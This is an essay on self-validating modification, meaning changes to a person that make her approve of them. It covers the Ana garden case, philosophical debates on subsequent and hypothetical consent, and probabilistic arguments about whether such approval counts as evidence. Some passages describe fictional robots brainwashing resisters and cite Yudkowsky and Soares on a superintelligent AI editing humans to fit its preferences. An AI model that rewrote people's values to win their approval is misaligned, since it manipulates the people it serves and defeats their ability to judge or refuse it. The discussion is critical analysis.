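# Self-validating modification: when people are altered so that they approve of the alteration

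## What a self-validating modification is

A self-validating modification is a change an agent makes to a person that also changes the standards by which she judges it, so that she later approves of it. It changes what she values or how things feel to her. The definition covers any method that has this effect, which might include brain surgery, a drug, a programme of indoctrination or years of skilled persuasion.

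We usually give great weight to a person's own judgment of what was done to her. If a patient says that an operation was worth the pain, few people would tell her she is wrong. But a self-validating modification produces the person's approval of it, so it is unclear how much weight that approval should still carry. The approval is sincere and can't be dismissed as a lie, but she would also have approved of a terrible change if the agent had done its work well.

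### Ana and the garden

Suppose Ana can live an open life in the world, with its risks, or live in a comfortable garden with no way out. She rates the open life 8 out of 10 and the garden 2. An agent then alters her without her asking and puts her in the garden. She now rates the garden 10 and the open life 1, and she is grateful.

| | Open life | Sealed garden |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's earlier self | 8 | 2 |
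| Ana's later self | 1 | 10 |

The earlier self and the later self are the same woman before and after the change, treated as two sources of judgement. By the earlier self's ratings, the agent took Ana from 8 to 2, a loss of six points. By the later self's ratings, it took her from 1 to 10, a gain of nine. If we instead rate each life by the standards Ana holds while living it, she gains two points, because she would have rated her life 8 had the agent left her alone and she now rates it 10. The arithmetic is correct in all three, so people who disagree about Ana disagree about which ratings to compare.

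Averaging the two selves' scores favours the garden, by 6 to 4.5, but the average is a questionable compromise because the agent determined the later self's scores. If it had wanted Ana in a cellar, it could have made her later self give the cellar a 10 instead, and the average would have moved in the cellar's favour. It is also unclear whether a point on the earlier self's scale measures the same amount as a point on the later self's. An agent that can change what Ana values can presumably also change how readily she gives a 10.

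Now suppose a rescuer arrives. If he only carries Ana out of the garden, he leaves her in a life she rates 1, the lowest rating in the table. So he may decide to restore her old values first. She will beg him not to, but once he has done it, she will rate the open life 8 again and thank him for getting her out. His restoration is then a self-validating modification too, because he changed her standards against her will and she approves of the change by the standards he restored. Ana approves of whichever modification was made last, so if there is a reason to prefer the rescuer's to the agent's, it can't be her approval afterwards.

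The example of the rescuer also shows that a modification can fit the definition whether it is good or bad. Treating a patient's severe depression may restore her wish to live, and so make her glad she was treated. This fits the definition as well as the garden example does, and most people would say that treating her was good.

Some cases resemble Ana's but aren't self-validating modification. If she praised the garden because the agent had threatened her, her words would have changed but not her standards. If the agent had falsely told her that the garden had a gate, she might rate it highly by her old standards, but the rating would fall once she discovered there was no gate. A sedative might keep her cheerful in the garden while she still said she would rather be outside. And people with few options often come to like what they have without anyone setting out to change them, which philosophers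 call adaptive preference. Ana's approval is harder to dislodge than approval produced by threats or deception, because she is still glad even after she is told everything the agent did and why, and shown her old ratings in her own handwriting.

### By-product and design

Many ordinary changes work somewhat like this. Parents come to love a particular child and then judge parenthood partly through that love. Schools teach pupils to care about novels or proofs, and adults who care about such things tend to think the compulsory lessons were worth it. Military training turns many civilians who would hate to be shouted at before dawn into soldiers who are proud of having gone through it. Becoming a parent is also a standard example of what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something she could not otherwise have known and changes what she cares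 about.

In such cases the approval is mostly a by-product. The couple wanted a child, the school wanted educated adults, and the army wanted people who would hold a position under fire. Approval often followed, but it did not have to. Some parents regret having had children, some former pupils hate school for the rest of their lives, and some veterans turn against the army that trained them.

Unlike an army training recruits, Ana's agent is trying to secure her approval. One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to ask what the army or the agent would do if the approval didn't appear. An army whose recruits fight well but detest their sergeants has most of what it wanted. Ana's agent would alter her again if the first alteration left her doubtful or resentful.

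The line between them is blurred. Armies cultivate pride on purpose, since proud soldiers fight better, and a religious sect may want its converts to be devoted to the process of conversion as well as to the creed. These cases differ in how free the person still is to say that the whole thing was a mistake. If she is free to say so and doesn't, that is some evidence in favor of the change, but if the agent kept working on her until she had no objections left, her thanks show only that it stopped at that point.

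### Two stories

Science fiction writers described the designed version of the problem early. In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them tells a dealer in rival machines that they have already eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. The humanoids forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them and fails. After surgery, he has no memory of his former life and says he is happy in their care.

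Sledge is not quite like Ana, because he has forgotten the life he lost and cannot compare it with his new one. The hero of *The Humanoids*, Williamson's 1949 follow-up to the story, comes closer. He fights the robots throughout the novel, until they brainwash him and he wakes up seeing no reason to resist. Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he had intended a tragic ending, seen through the eyes of people brainwashed into believing they were happy. But he had reviews from about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers read the ending the same way. Readers had only the altered man's contentment to go on, and they could not agree whether he had been rescued or defeated.

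In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), the powerful party announces the alteration in advance and offers compensation for it. A human starship meets the Babyeaters, who believe that morality requires them to eat most of their own children, and the Superhappies, who have rid themselves of pain and have far better technology than the other two species. The Superhappies cannot bear the others' suffering. In a passage reproduced in All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, they propose to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species" and to compensate each species for what it has to change. A utility function is the ranking of outcomes that guides a creature's choices. Humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. In one ending, humanity accepts. In the other, the crew blows up an inhabited star system, killing billions of people, to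 close the aliens' route to the rest of humanity, and one crew member sends a last message praising occasional unhappiness.

According to *Three Worlds Collide*, a fan-written guide on TV Tropes, Yudkowsky regards the ending with the explosion as the good one, but many of his readers disagree. The essay on All The Tropes, another fan site, lists a preference for the bargain among the most common reactions to the story. Its explanation is that people recoil from a life of mere pleasure because it would lack friendship, creation and discovery, and the Superhappies have all of these. The plot also makes refusing the bargain harder to defend. The Superhappies see human childhood much as the humans see the Babyeaters' treatment of their young, and the humans would gladly alter the Babyeaters. A reader who approves of that has to explain why humans should be exempt.

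The question arises for superintelligent AI because a system with enough power over people could satisfy them by changing what satisfies them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think an AI is unlikely to keep humans at all, but argue that one that did would probably want to edit them. One possibility they include is an AI that lets humanity develop but steers that development towards its own preferences.

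### Three jobs for later approval

People who argue about a case like Ana's tend to cite her gratitude or dismiss it without saying what role they think it plays. It might play three roles, which are different enough that an argument about one can fail to affect the others.

Ana's gratitude might authorise the act. Consent changes what people are allowed to do to each other. A surgeon's cut, for example, would normally be an assault if the patient hadn't agreed to it. If Ana's thanks can work as consent, then either the agent never wronged her or her thanks undid the wrong. But people usually give permission before an act, while they can still refuse, and Ana gave hers after the act had removed her wish to refuse.

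As evidence, Ana's gratitude can indicate whether the alteration was good or bad but can't make it so, just as a thermometer can indicate a fever but can't cause one. The evidence is only as strong as the connection between her gratitude and whether the change was in fact good. Her opinion carries some weight because she has lived both lives, while her earlier self had lived only one. But it is less reliable because the agent that altered her also made her approve of the change.

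Ana's satisfaction may also be part of what makes her life good. On some theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she is content with it or gets what she wants. If one of those theories is right, Ana's contentment is itself the benefit, or a good share of it, rather than just evidence of a further benefit. It may then matter very little that an agent installed it, since a person made happy by underhand means may still be happy.

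Approving of an act afterwards can settle one question about it and leave others open. Suppose a trustee takes a client's savings without asking, invests them, and doubles them. The client's delight is good evidence that she is better off, but the trustee still had no right to touch the money. Or suppose a man borrows his neighbour's car without permission and dents it, and the neighbour, who is fond of him, says to forget it. That may well settle the grievance between them, but the car is still dented.

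Whether someone's approval is evidence that a change was good is also a separate question from whether the change left them better off. Suppose the agent could have made Ana grateful for any surroundings. Her gratitude is then no evidence that the garden is a good place to live, since the agent could have produced it anywhere. She may still be content there every day, and if welfare consists in contentment, her life is going well. The reverse can also happen. Suppose an army turns an indifferent conscript into a convinced opponent of a tyranny, and he loses both legs fighting it. He says he is glad the army changed him. He may be right that the change was good, and his approval may be evidence that it was, although he is plainly worse off than if the army had never called him up.

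So a critic can show that Ana never agreed to anything without showing that she is badly off, and her happiness doesn't answer the complaint that nobody asked her. These claims are easy to confuse because the same words of thanks seem to support all of them.

Observers need to know different things depending on what they have to decide. A court considering whether to punish the agent would want to know whether Ana's thanks can count as permission. Someone the agent has offered the same alteration, with Ana's testimonial, would want to know how strong the testimonial is as evidence. The rescuer at the garden wall needs to know how well Ana's life is going now before he restores her, since he would be ending a life that she rates at 10.

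## Can approval given afterwards count as consent?

Ana's thanks could authorise her alteration only if they count as subsequent consent, meaning consent given after the act it is meant to permit. The philosophers who defended subsequent consent were mostly thinking of milder interference, such as parents restricting their children or a passer-by pulling a stranger off an unsafe bridge, but their arguments are general enough to apply to her case.

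### The parent's wager

The debate began with Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972), an essay on when we may limit people's freedom for their own good. Young children judge their own interests badly and struggle to delay pleasure, so parents may overrule them, and sometimes must. Dworkin thought this power was morally limited by "future-oriented consent", which concerns what the child will come to welcome rather than what he welcomes now. He described parental restriction as a wager that the child would later recognize it as wise.

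A parent may expect a child to approve of the rules eventually, but the child may grow up and conclude that they were stupid. That possibility gives a conscientious parent a reason to think hard before imposing them. Ana's agent runs no such risk, because it decides what she will think afterwards.

Dworkin was wary of treating adults in the same way. Some philosophers had argued that when we coerce an irrational adult, we only do what he would do himself if he were fully rational, so we aren't opposing his will. Dworkin thought it better to admit that we are interfering with him. For adults, he asked what restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. He also warned that arguments about what is rational can be disguised arguments about values.

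Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed Dworkin's brief suggestion into a theory. She defined a paternalistic act as coercive interference with a person's actions or state, mainly for that person's welfare. Because it includes interference with a person's state, the definition covers a well-meaning agent that rewrites someone's values. People have a right against such interference, so Carter looked for what could remove that right. She proposed a condition, based on actual consent, that she held to be both necessary and sufficient.

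Donald Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out the core of her condition. The person must either explicitly consent beforehand, or afterwards explicitly consent or be disposed to do so when asked or on learning some relevant fact. The disposition clause covers people whom nobody has asked. For example, a man pulled off a bridge may be furious until he hears that it was about to collapse. If he would consent once he knew this, the condition is met.

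Ana easily meets the second half of this condition, since she consents explicitly and continues to consent after hearing all the facts. Carter did not want to accept every such case, so she added further conditions, one of which Van De Veer connects with an example of brainwashing. Some exclusion of this kind is clearly needed, but it changes the theory. A brainwashed person's consent may be as sincere and well informed as anyone else's, and it comes no later. The way it came about must be what disqualifies it, so a theory that excludes it also has to explain which causes invalidate consent and which don't.

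### Rights, theft and changes of mind

Van De Veer made a more basic objection, that a person who can waive a right still has it until she waives it. Suppose the agent alters Ana on Monday and she waives her right against alteration on Friday. She still had the right on Monday, so the agent violated it. For the waiver to make Monday's act permissible, it would apparently have to work backwards in time, which Van De Veer called "surpassingly mysterious".

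It is much easier to see how Ana's words on Friday could change what the agent owes her from Friday on. People often forgive debts and drop lawsuits, but dropping a lawsuit doesn't show that the defendant had permission. Tziporah Kasachkoff made this point in "Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?" (1994) with an example that Gunderson repeats in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008). If someone steals my property and I later approve, my approval doesn't turn the theft into a loan.

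Gunderson also argues from the purpose of rights. A right to refuse treatment protects a patient from doctors who are sure they know what is good for her. It would protect her very little if they could operate first and wait to see whether she approved. It wouldn't protect her at all against an agent like Ana's, because the agent could cause her to waive the right in the course of violating it.

Kasachkoff also asked what to do about people who keep changing their minds. A woman may resent her strict upbringing at twenty, feel grateful for it at thirty and resent it again at forty, and it would be odd if her parents' conduct became permissible or impermissible each time she changed her mind. Douglas Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, gives the example of Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds ice cream until he eats his vegetables. The father needs to know at dinner whether he may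 do this, and he can't consult Billy's eventual opinion then. Billy might grow up stubborn, or be killed by a bus before he forms an opinion. Husak thinks the father was justified in any case, because the restriction was small and the benefit to Billy's health was likely.

C. L. Ten reaches a similar conclusion about the man on the bridge in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*. If the man condemns his rescuers once he knows the facts, they should not stop him again, but they were still right to stop him the first time, provided they didn't know he would object. On this view, his later opinion affects what people may do next but not whether the earlier act was justified.

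Husak also objects that Dworkin was never talking about consent, since a person can welcome an event without having agreed to it. He imagines a man whose wife leaves him and breaks his heart. The man later marries someone he loves more and decides that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depends on whether he agreed to separate, his first wife can't cite his present happiness as proof that he did. Gratitude doesn't imply consent either. Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, describes it as what we tend to feel when others benefit us out of good will, which they can do with or without our permission.

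### Consent as not minding

Eric Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, agrees that gratitude is not consent and thinks that earlier defenders confused the two. He imagines that a poisonous scorpion crawls into his bag and a prankster, who knows no more about it than he does, throws the bag into a river. Chwang can be glad that this happened and still demand money for his waterlogged belongings. He can also consent to something he doesn't want, such as eating at a friend's favourite restaurant when he prefers his own.

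On Chwang's account, consent requires not minding. A person who doesn't mind an act, in his sense, gives up any claim to compensation and any right to press charges, even if she would have preferred that it had not happened. He gives the example of a graduate student who cited a draft of his paper in a dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no desire for the citation, but he didn't mind it and said so. He argues that people who consent in advance have this same attitude, and that there is nothing mysterious about having it afterwards.

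The rest of his defence is an argument from parity. Everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible. Chwang tries to show that each objection to subsequent consent also applies to prior consent, and so is no reason to accept one and reject the other.

One objection to counting later approval as consent is that people remember past hardships too fondly. Chwang replies that people are also too hopeful about the future, and agree to things without considering the drawbacks. Another objection, from Kasachkoff, concerns changes of mind. But patients also waver before an operation, and we can't simply accept their most recent answer. If a patient refused yesterday while sober and agrees today while drunk, yesterday's answer probably deserves more weight.

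Van De Veer also objected that subsequent consent makes the morality of an act depend on luck, because lightning might kill the person before she can consent. Chwang replies that an act can be judged by the actual facts or by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose a patient refuses surgery, but a meddler convinces the surgeon that she agreed. The surgeon operated without consent if we judge by the facts, so relying on prior consent also leaves the morality of the act to luck. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, but neither did a rescuer who had every reason to expect later consent from someone whom lightning then killed. The objection works only if the critic judges subsequent consent by the facts and prior consent by expectations.

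These replies show that subsequent consent isn't uniquely prone to error, but they don't address the fact that only prior consent gives the patient control over what happens to her body. If a surgeon needs her agreement beforehand, he has to stop when she refuses. If he needs it only afterwards, he has already operated by the time she refuses, and her refusal can affect only the consequences for him.

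The idea of giving up compensation raises a similar difficulty. A patient who agreed to her operation has no claim against the surgeon to give up, but someone who says afterwards that she won't press charges seems to have had a claim and let it go. Chwang tentatively suggests calling the attitude he has in mind forgiveness. But forgiveness ordinarily presupposes a wrong, so if Ana is offering forgiveness, she is confirming that the agent wronged her.

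Chwang also considers Don Juan, who has sex with women despite their refusal because he justifiably believes they always change their minds afterwards. This is rape, and it looks like a decisive counterexample. Chwang first suggests that we may be picturing women who are grateful, and he says that if a woman merely didn't mind afterwards, Don Juan was arguably permitted to proceed. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject his account. His better reply is that in sexual matters, refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at any other time, which also explains why someone who agreed yesterday may refuse today.

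If sex needs this special rule because it is so intimate, then changing what a person values surely needs it too. In both cases the rule should presumably require agreement at the time, because otherwise an agent could escape it by not asking. The agent then couldn't defend itself by pointing out that Ana never refused, since it never asked her.

### The mad scientist

In the case closest to Ana's, Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting to what he has done to them. Chwang begins by treating this as another change of mind. The victim had one opinion before the brainwashing and a different one after it, and the earlier opinion surely counts for more. He treats this as a result that any good theory of changing minds has to deliver, and doesn't derive it from anything else.

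Chwang sees that this won't cover every case. Children raised in a cult may later consent to all its restrictions, and they had no earlier opinion for the indoctrination to replace. The same is true of children with an ordinary good upbringing, whose parents also instil the values by which the children later judge them. To tell these cases apart, Chwang looks at what caused the consent. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing the person's own reasoning, whereas the man pulled off the bridge can still use his reason to decide whether he minds.

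Chwang argues that brainwashing can invalidate consent given beforehand as well as consent given afterwards. If a scientist brainwashes you today into agreeing to something he will do tomorrow, your agreement is worthless even though it comes first. Chwang concludes that the validity of consent depends on the causal relations between events, not their order, but he leaves open which relations are acceptable.

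So even the fullest defence of subsequent consent does not justify what an agent did if it installed Ana's approval directly. The rescuers on the bridge interfered with a man's movements but not with the judgement he would later use to assess them, whereas Ana's agent interfered with her judgement itself. On Chwang's view, an agent that changed her over several years by offering her good arguments would have a stronger case. But that case would rest on the arguments, and her thanks would count only because of them.

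### The nose and the cliff

In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Angela Sun (2025) argues that Chwang is also wrong about ordinary cases, in which nobody has tampered with anyone's mind. A man breaks his nose and agrees to surgery to restore its function. He clearly refuses the surgeon's offer of cosmetic work, but the surgeon, who is very good at predicting which patients will be pleased, does it anyway. The man wakes up, loves his new nose and says he would have agreed had he known how it would look. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him.

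Chwang could reply that the example relies on gratitude, which he has already set aside. Sun therefore changes it so that the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years no longer minds. He is never glad about the surgery, but he does have the attitude that Chwang identifies with consent. Sun argues that Chwang's view then implies that the surgeon did not act wrongly. It is hard to believe that a surgeon can be cleared of operating on someone against his will because the man eventually got over it.

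Sun's main example is a real event, shown in a video that spread widely in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands on a cliff, attached to a rope for a hundred-metre swing into a canyon. She is terrified and says repeatedly that she doesn't want to jump or to be pushed. Her boyfriend, Clayton, assures her that he won't push her, then pushes her and laughs. Jessica later told an interviewer that she had asked him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that once she was back on the ground she was glad he had.

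Clayton therefore had Jessica's permission beforehand and her approval afterwards, and lacked her consent only when he pushed her. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because consent to what others do to our bodies must always be revocable. Her first reason is that Jessica could not know in advance how she would feel on the edge. Her second is that consent protects bodily integrity as well as considered choices. Sun takes bodily integrity to concern a person's experience of her own body at a given moment, so Jessica's fear counts even if it clouds her judgement.

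Sun also thinks we should set a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it. Acting on someone's body without valid consent is a serious wrong, but holding back from someone who did consent usually isn't, so it is safer to err by holding back.

Sun doesn't conclude that all interference without consent is wrong. If a woman in a mental breakdown is likely to kill herself, her family may be right to commit her to hospital while she begs them not to. Sun thinks the guilt they feel is still appropriate, because they have overridden something that mattered. The danger she was in justifies their decision, and would have justified it even if she never thanked them.

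### Odysseus and the Subtle Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him, because the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore his pleas even if he claims to have changed his mind, since this is the change he wanted to guard against. Husak thinks the original order makes no difference, because the song drives Odysseus mad and the crew would be equally justified in restraining a madman who had never asked them to.

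In *Fickle consent* (2013), Tom Dougherty discusses a version of the Sirens story that the philosopher Andy Egan devised, in which the song doesn't drive its hearers mad. The Subtle Sirens' song leaves them calm and rational and changes only what they want. Odysseus had wanted to get home to his wife and son, but after hearing the song he wants to stay near the island and listen, and he lucidly orders his crew to untie him. Dougherty calls the change temporary, but Sun makes it permanent in her retelling, which is closer to Ana's case.

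Dougherty thinks the crew should untie Odysseus, because otherwise they are holding a rational man against his will, which is close to kidnapping. Most people disagreed in a show of hands at a philosophy conference, where 27 said the crew could permissibly keep him tied up and 10 said they couldn't.

Dougherty defends the general principle that, outside binding contracts, a person's present refusal takes priority over her past consent, as long as she is in a fit state to refuse. He doesn't think respect for autonomy alone can explain this, because Odysseus would still be living by his own decision if the crew followed his earlier order. Nor can we say that his past self has no authority over his present self, because promises bind people. Dougherty argues instead that a rule favouring present consent serves people's interests best overall, since it leaves them free to change their minds and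 makes others less likely to be mistaken about whether they consent.

These reasons look weaker in the case of the Subtle Sirens. We want to be free to change our minds largely because we learn things and our circumstances change, but Odysseus foresaw this particular change and gave an order about it. The crew also know exactly what he said both times. The remaining worry on Dougherty's side is that if the rule lets people restrain anyone whose calm change of mind they blame on an outside influence, they will restrain many who have simply changed their minds.

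How long the change lasts matters a lot. If it wears off when the ship is out of earshot, the crew need to hold Odysseus for perhaps an afternoon, and his earlier order seems enough to justify that. If it is permanent, he will keep trying to return to the island, and the crew would have to be his jailers for life. One order given before the voyage can hardly authorise that. They would have a good case for keeping him tied only until they were sure the change was permanent.

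Later approval is a bad guide for the crew in the permanent case. Odysseus will thank them if they let him go and resent them if they take him home, but he would do so whatever the song had made him want. His present refusal is a better basis for his claim to be untied than his future thanks. Even if the crew must untie him, it doesn't follow that the Sirens had permission to change him. Under Sun's two standards, an altered person's words may be enough to refuse a new interference but not enough to count as consent to the old one. Ana's plea to the rescuer to leave her alone may therefore carry more weight than her thanks to the agent.

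### What the unaltered person would have agreed to

An agent can obtain later approval by altering the person who gives it. It can't obtain hypothetical consent this way, provided that hypothetical consent means what the person, as she was before the change, would have agreed to if she had been able to answer. If it meant what she would have agreed to with her new values, every alteration that made her approve of it would count as consented to.

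In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch starts with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Giving her one seems permissible because she would have agreed if she had been awake. There are two good reasons to doubt that this hypothetical consent matters. First, consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, just as water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't relieve a man's thirst. Second, the hypothetical consent may add nothing. If the patient would agree because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

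Enoch answers the second doubt by pointing out that the unconscious patient might agree for any number of reasons. She might be afraid of death, feel a duty to her family or want to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would agree, whatever her reason, then the agreement itself makes it permissible, much as it does when an awake patient says yes.

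To answer the first doubt, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would refuse treatment. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions because of a religious commitment that is central to who she is. The other is terrified of needles, but he regards the fear as a nuisance and would like to be rid of it. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the second patient, and that treating the first is at least more troubling because it is an assault on her very self.

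Enoch denies that the difference between the two cases is explained by how the two people will feel when they wake up. The frightened man will probably be relieved and the Christian Scientist distressed, but Enoch says the difference remains even if the Christian Scientist turns out to be perfectly happy about the transfusion. If he is right, people's deep commitments at the time of the act matter here in a way that their later approval doesn't.

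According to Enoch, consent can protect two things: nonalienation, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the final say over certain matters. If his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she still overrules him about his own dinner. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, since an act may fit a person's commitments even though nobody asked her. It can't serve sovereignty, because when someone has the right to decide and has decided, it is irrelevant that she would have decided differently in other conditions. Enoch thinks this is why hypothetical consent can never justify sex with someone who has refused.

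When nobody can ask a person for her consent, what she would have agreed to unaltered can stand in for it if the act fits what she deeply cares about. Treatment for a patient too depressed to make any decision could qualify, if she regards her despair as the frightened man regards his fear of needles. What the agent did to Ana could not qualify, because it could have asked her and she rated the garden 2 out of 10.

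The rescuer is in a better position than the agent, because the unaltered Ana would presumably have agreed to have her old values restored. But Ana is now awake and begging him not to do it, so hypothetical consent can't resolve the concern for sovereignty. Her commitment to the garden may also be as deep as any she had before. Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that a preference can fail to be autonomous because of the part injustice played in forming it. If that holds for a preference an agent has installed, the rescuer may owe less deference to Ana's wish to stay than to an ordinary refusal. He would still be changing her mind without her consent, and to justify that he would need to show either that the garden is bad for her or that the wrong done to her is worth undoing against her will.

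## Does later approval show that the change was good?

Ana's thanks may be evidence that the agent did her good, even if they don't count as permission. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely she would have been to thank the agent if the change had been bad, and we can't tell that from her thanks alone.

Suppose a woman has undergone a change that we initially think is equally likely to be good or bad. She is an ordinary judge, who approves of 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 good changes and 100 bad ones, she would approve of 90 good ones and 20 bad ones. Since 90 of those 110 are good, her approval raises the probability that this change was good from 50% to about 82%.

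Now suppose an agent makes its subject approve in 95% of cases, whether the change is good or bad. Of the same 200 changes, she approves of 95 good ones and 95 bad ones, so the probability that a change she approves of is good remains 50%. Although she approves more often than the ordinary judge, and perhaps more warmly, her approval is no evidence that a change was good.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two approval rates. For the ordinary judge it is 90 to 20, so her approval multiplies the odds that the change was good by 4.5. Approval from a second ordinary judge who formed her opinion independently would multiply them by 4.5 again, bringing the probability to about 95%. For the person built to approve, the ratio is 1, so that person's approval leaves the odds unchanged. Even a thousand grateful letters from people the agent has altered in this way would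 give a newcomer no more reason to accept its offer than she had before.

Often an observer doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the judge. If she is equally likely to be ordinary or to have been built by an agent to approve, she will approve of 92.5% of good changes and 57.5% of bad ones, and her approval raises the probability that the change was good to only about 62%. A suspicion of tampering therefore removes much of her approval's value as evidence, even if nobody can prove the tampering. How close real indoctrination, forced treatment or brain stimulation comes to producing approval regardless of merit is an empirical question.

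The calculation also assumes that a change can be good or bad independently of whether the person approves. Without some other standard, nobody could work out that the ordinary judge approves of 20% of bad changes.

### What can still inform

An agent that alters people so that they approve of the alteration will probably sometimes fail to get their approval, and those failures can be informative. Suppose it makes 100 good changes and 100 bad ones, and secures approval for 99 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones. Approval then raises the probability that a change was good only from 50% to 51%. But five of the six complaints are about bad changes, so a complaint makes it about 83% likely that the change was bad.

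A complaint is evidence that the change was bad only if the design for producing approval fails more often after bad changes than after good ones. If it fails 5% of the time either way, complaints are no better evidence than thanks. There is some reason to expect a difference, because a bad change may leave more pain or loneliness for the agent to cover up. But an observer would have to hear the complaint before Ana's agent altered her again.

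Ana can also report facts that other people can check. She may know whether the garden has a doctor, how much she sleeps and when she last had a visitor. If she says that life is wonderful and that she hasn't spoken to anyone for two years, an outsider can accept the second claim and judge for himself whether her life is good. He should still verify what he can, because the agent may have altered her memory as well as her values.

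The outsider relies on Ana's information but distrusts her judgement. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) illustrates this distinction with a weather forecaster who has plenty of data but is drunk. Someone who can see that she is drunk shouldn't simply adopt her forecast, even though her instruments may be working.

### When a later belief is no guide

Elga's adviser can also be one's own future self. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, usually called Reflection, for taking that self's opinions into account. If you learn that you will be 25% confident tomorrow that it will rain, you should be 25% confident now. In symbols, where Cr₀ is your present degree of belief, Cr₁ is your later one and A is any claim,

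Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

That is, your confidence in A, on the supposition that you will later have confidence r in it, should be r.

Reflection is attractive because a later self has usually learned more. It fails if something will distort the later belief. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) discusses David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are going to take it, Reflection implies that you should already be 99% confident that you can fly. In Elga's more familiar example, Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that he can drive, but he has good reason now to doubt it.

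According to Briggs, you can fully trust your later beliefs only if you are certain that you will have learned nothing false and drawn the right conclusions from what you learned. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs adds a second principle that subtracts the distortion you expect. If you are now 0.1% confident that you can fly, and you know that a drug will raise this to 99% without giving you any evidence, the expected distortion is 98.9 percentage points, and subtracting it returns you to 0.1%. Your future confidence is no evidence that you can fly, just as approval is no evidence that a change was good when an agent has fixed it at 95% whether or not the change was good.

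Distortion is often a matter of degree. In another of Briggs's examples, you will fully believe whatever a persuasive magician tells you about a coin toss, but there is only a 90% chance that he knows the result. If you will end up certain that the coin landed heads, you should now be 95% confident that it did, because he will be right half the time even if he is guessing.

It can also be hard to say whether a process distorts belief or improves it. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a university where the professors hold unusual views about when belief is justified, and who expects to leave believing in God. If she thinks the university will ruin her standards, her future belief should not affect what she believes now. If she thinks it will teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, she should start believing now. She might also think it will do some of each. Afterward,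 she will presumably call the experience an education even if it has ruined her standards.

### Reasonable later, unreasonable now

Ana's gratitude is more a preference than a belief, and there may be a further reason not to defer to future preferences. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) begins with an argument that nearly everyone uses. Harman was deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. By "glad" she means that she would prefer what happened to the alternative, whether or not she felt happy.

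The same reasoning can support much more doubtful choices. In Harman's main example, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they don't, his deafness will shape his friendships, interests and character. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish that he had turned out completely different, so they conclude that they shouldn't give him the implant. In another example, a fourteen-year-old girl reasons that if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she did it, so she should conceive now.

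Harman also imagines deciding whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others call her laziness. The army would make her tough and respectful of authority, and she would come to value those traits, so she would be glad she had joined. This is the closest of her examples to self-validating modification. Harman concedes that her future gladness may seem to show that she should join, but she thinks this argument fails in the same way as the others.

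She sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone delighted with choices that are ruining her, and cases in which it would rest on misleading evidence. Neither defect explains what is wrong with the arguments about Stevie and the teenager. Stevie's parents will know all the relevant facts, and it's reasonable to love one's child as he is.

To find the mistake, Harman states a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which might justify all these arguments. Under this principle, you should now prefer that something be the case if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

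Harman rejects the principle because Stevie's parents and the teenager can meet both conditions and still have no good reason to hold their later preference now. If the teenager has decided to conceive, she can foresee that she will reasonably be glad she did, but she should still prefer to wait until she is ready to be a mother. Harman thinks Stevie's parents should likewise prefer that he have the implant. She also rejects a weaker principle, on which the predicted preference would merely be a reasonable one to have now.

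She argues that the parents don't yet have the reason that will later support their preference. When Stevie is twenty, they will love a man with a particular character, and this love can make it reasonable to prefer that he became who he is, even if they admit that his life and theirs would have gone better with the implant. While he is a baby, they can't love him as that man, so their future love gives them no reason to prefer that he remain deaf.

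Harman thinks the principle for beliefs could be true even though the one for desires is false, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth of a given claim doesn't change between today and next year. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love and who we have become, which change over time.

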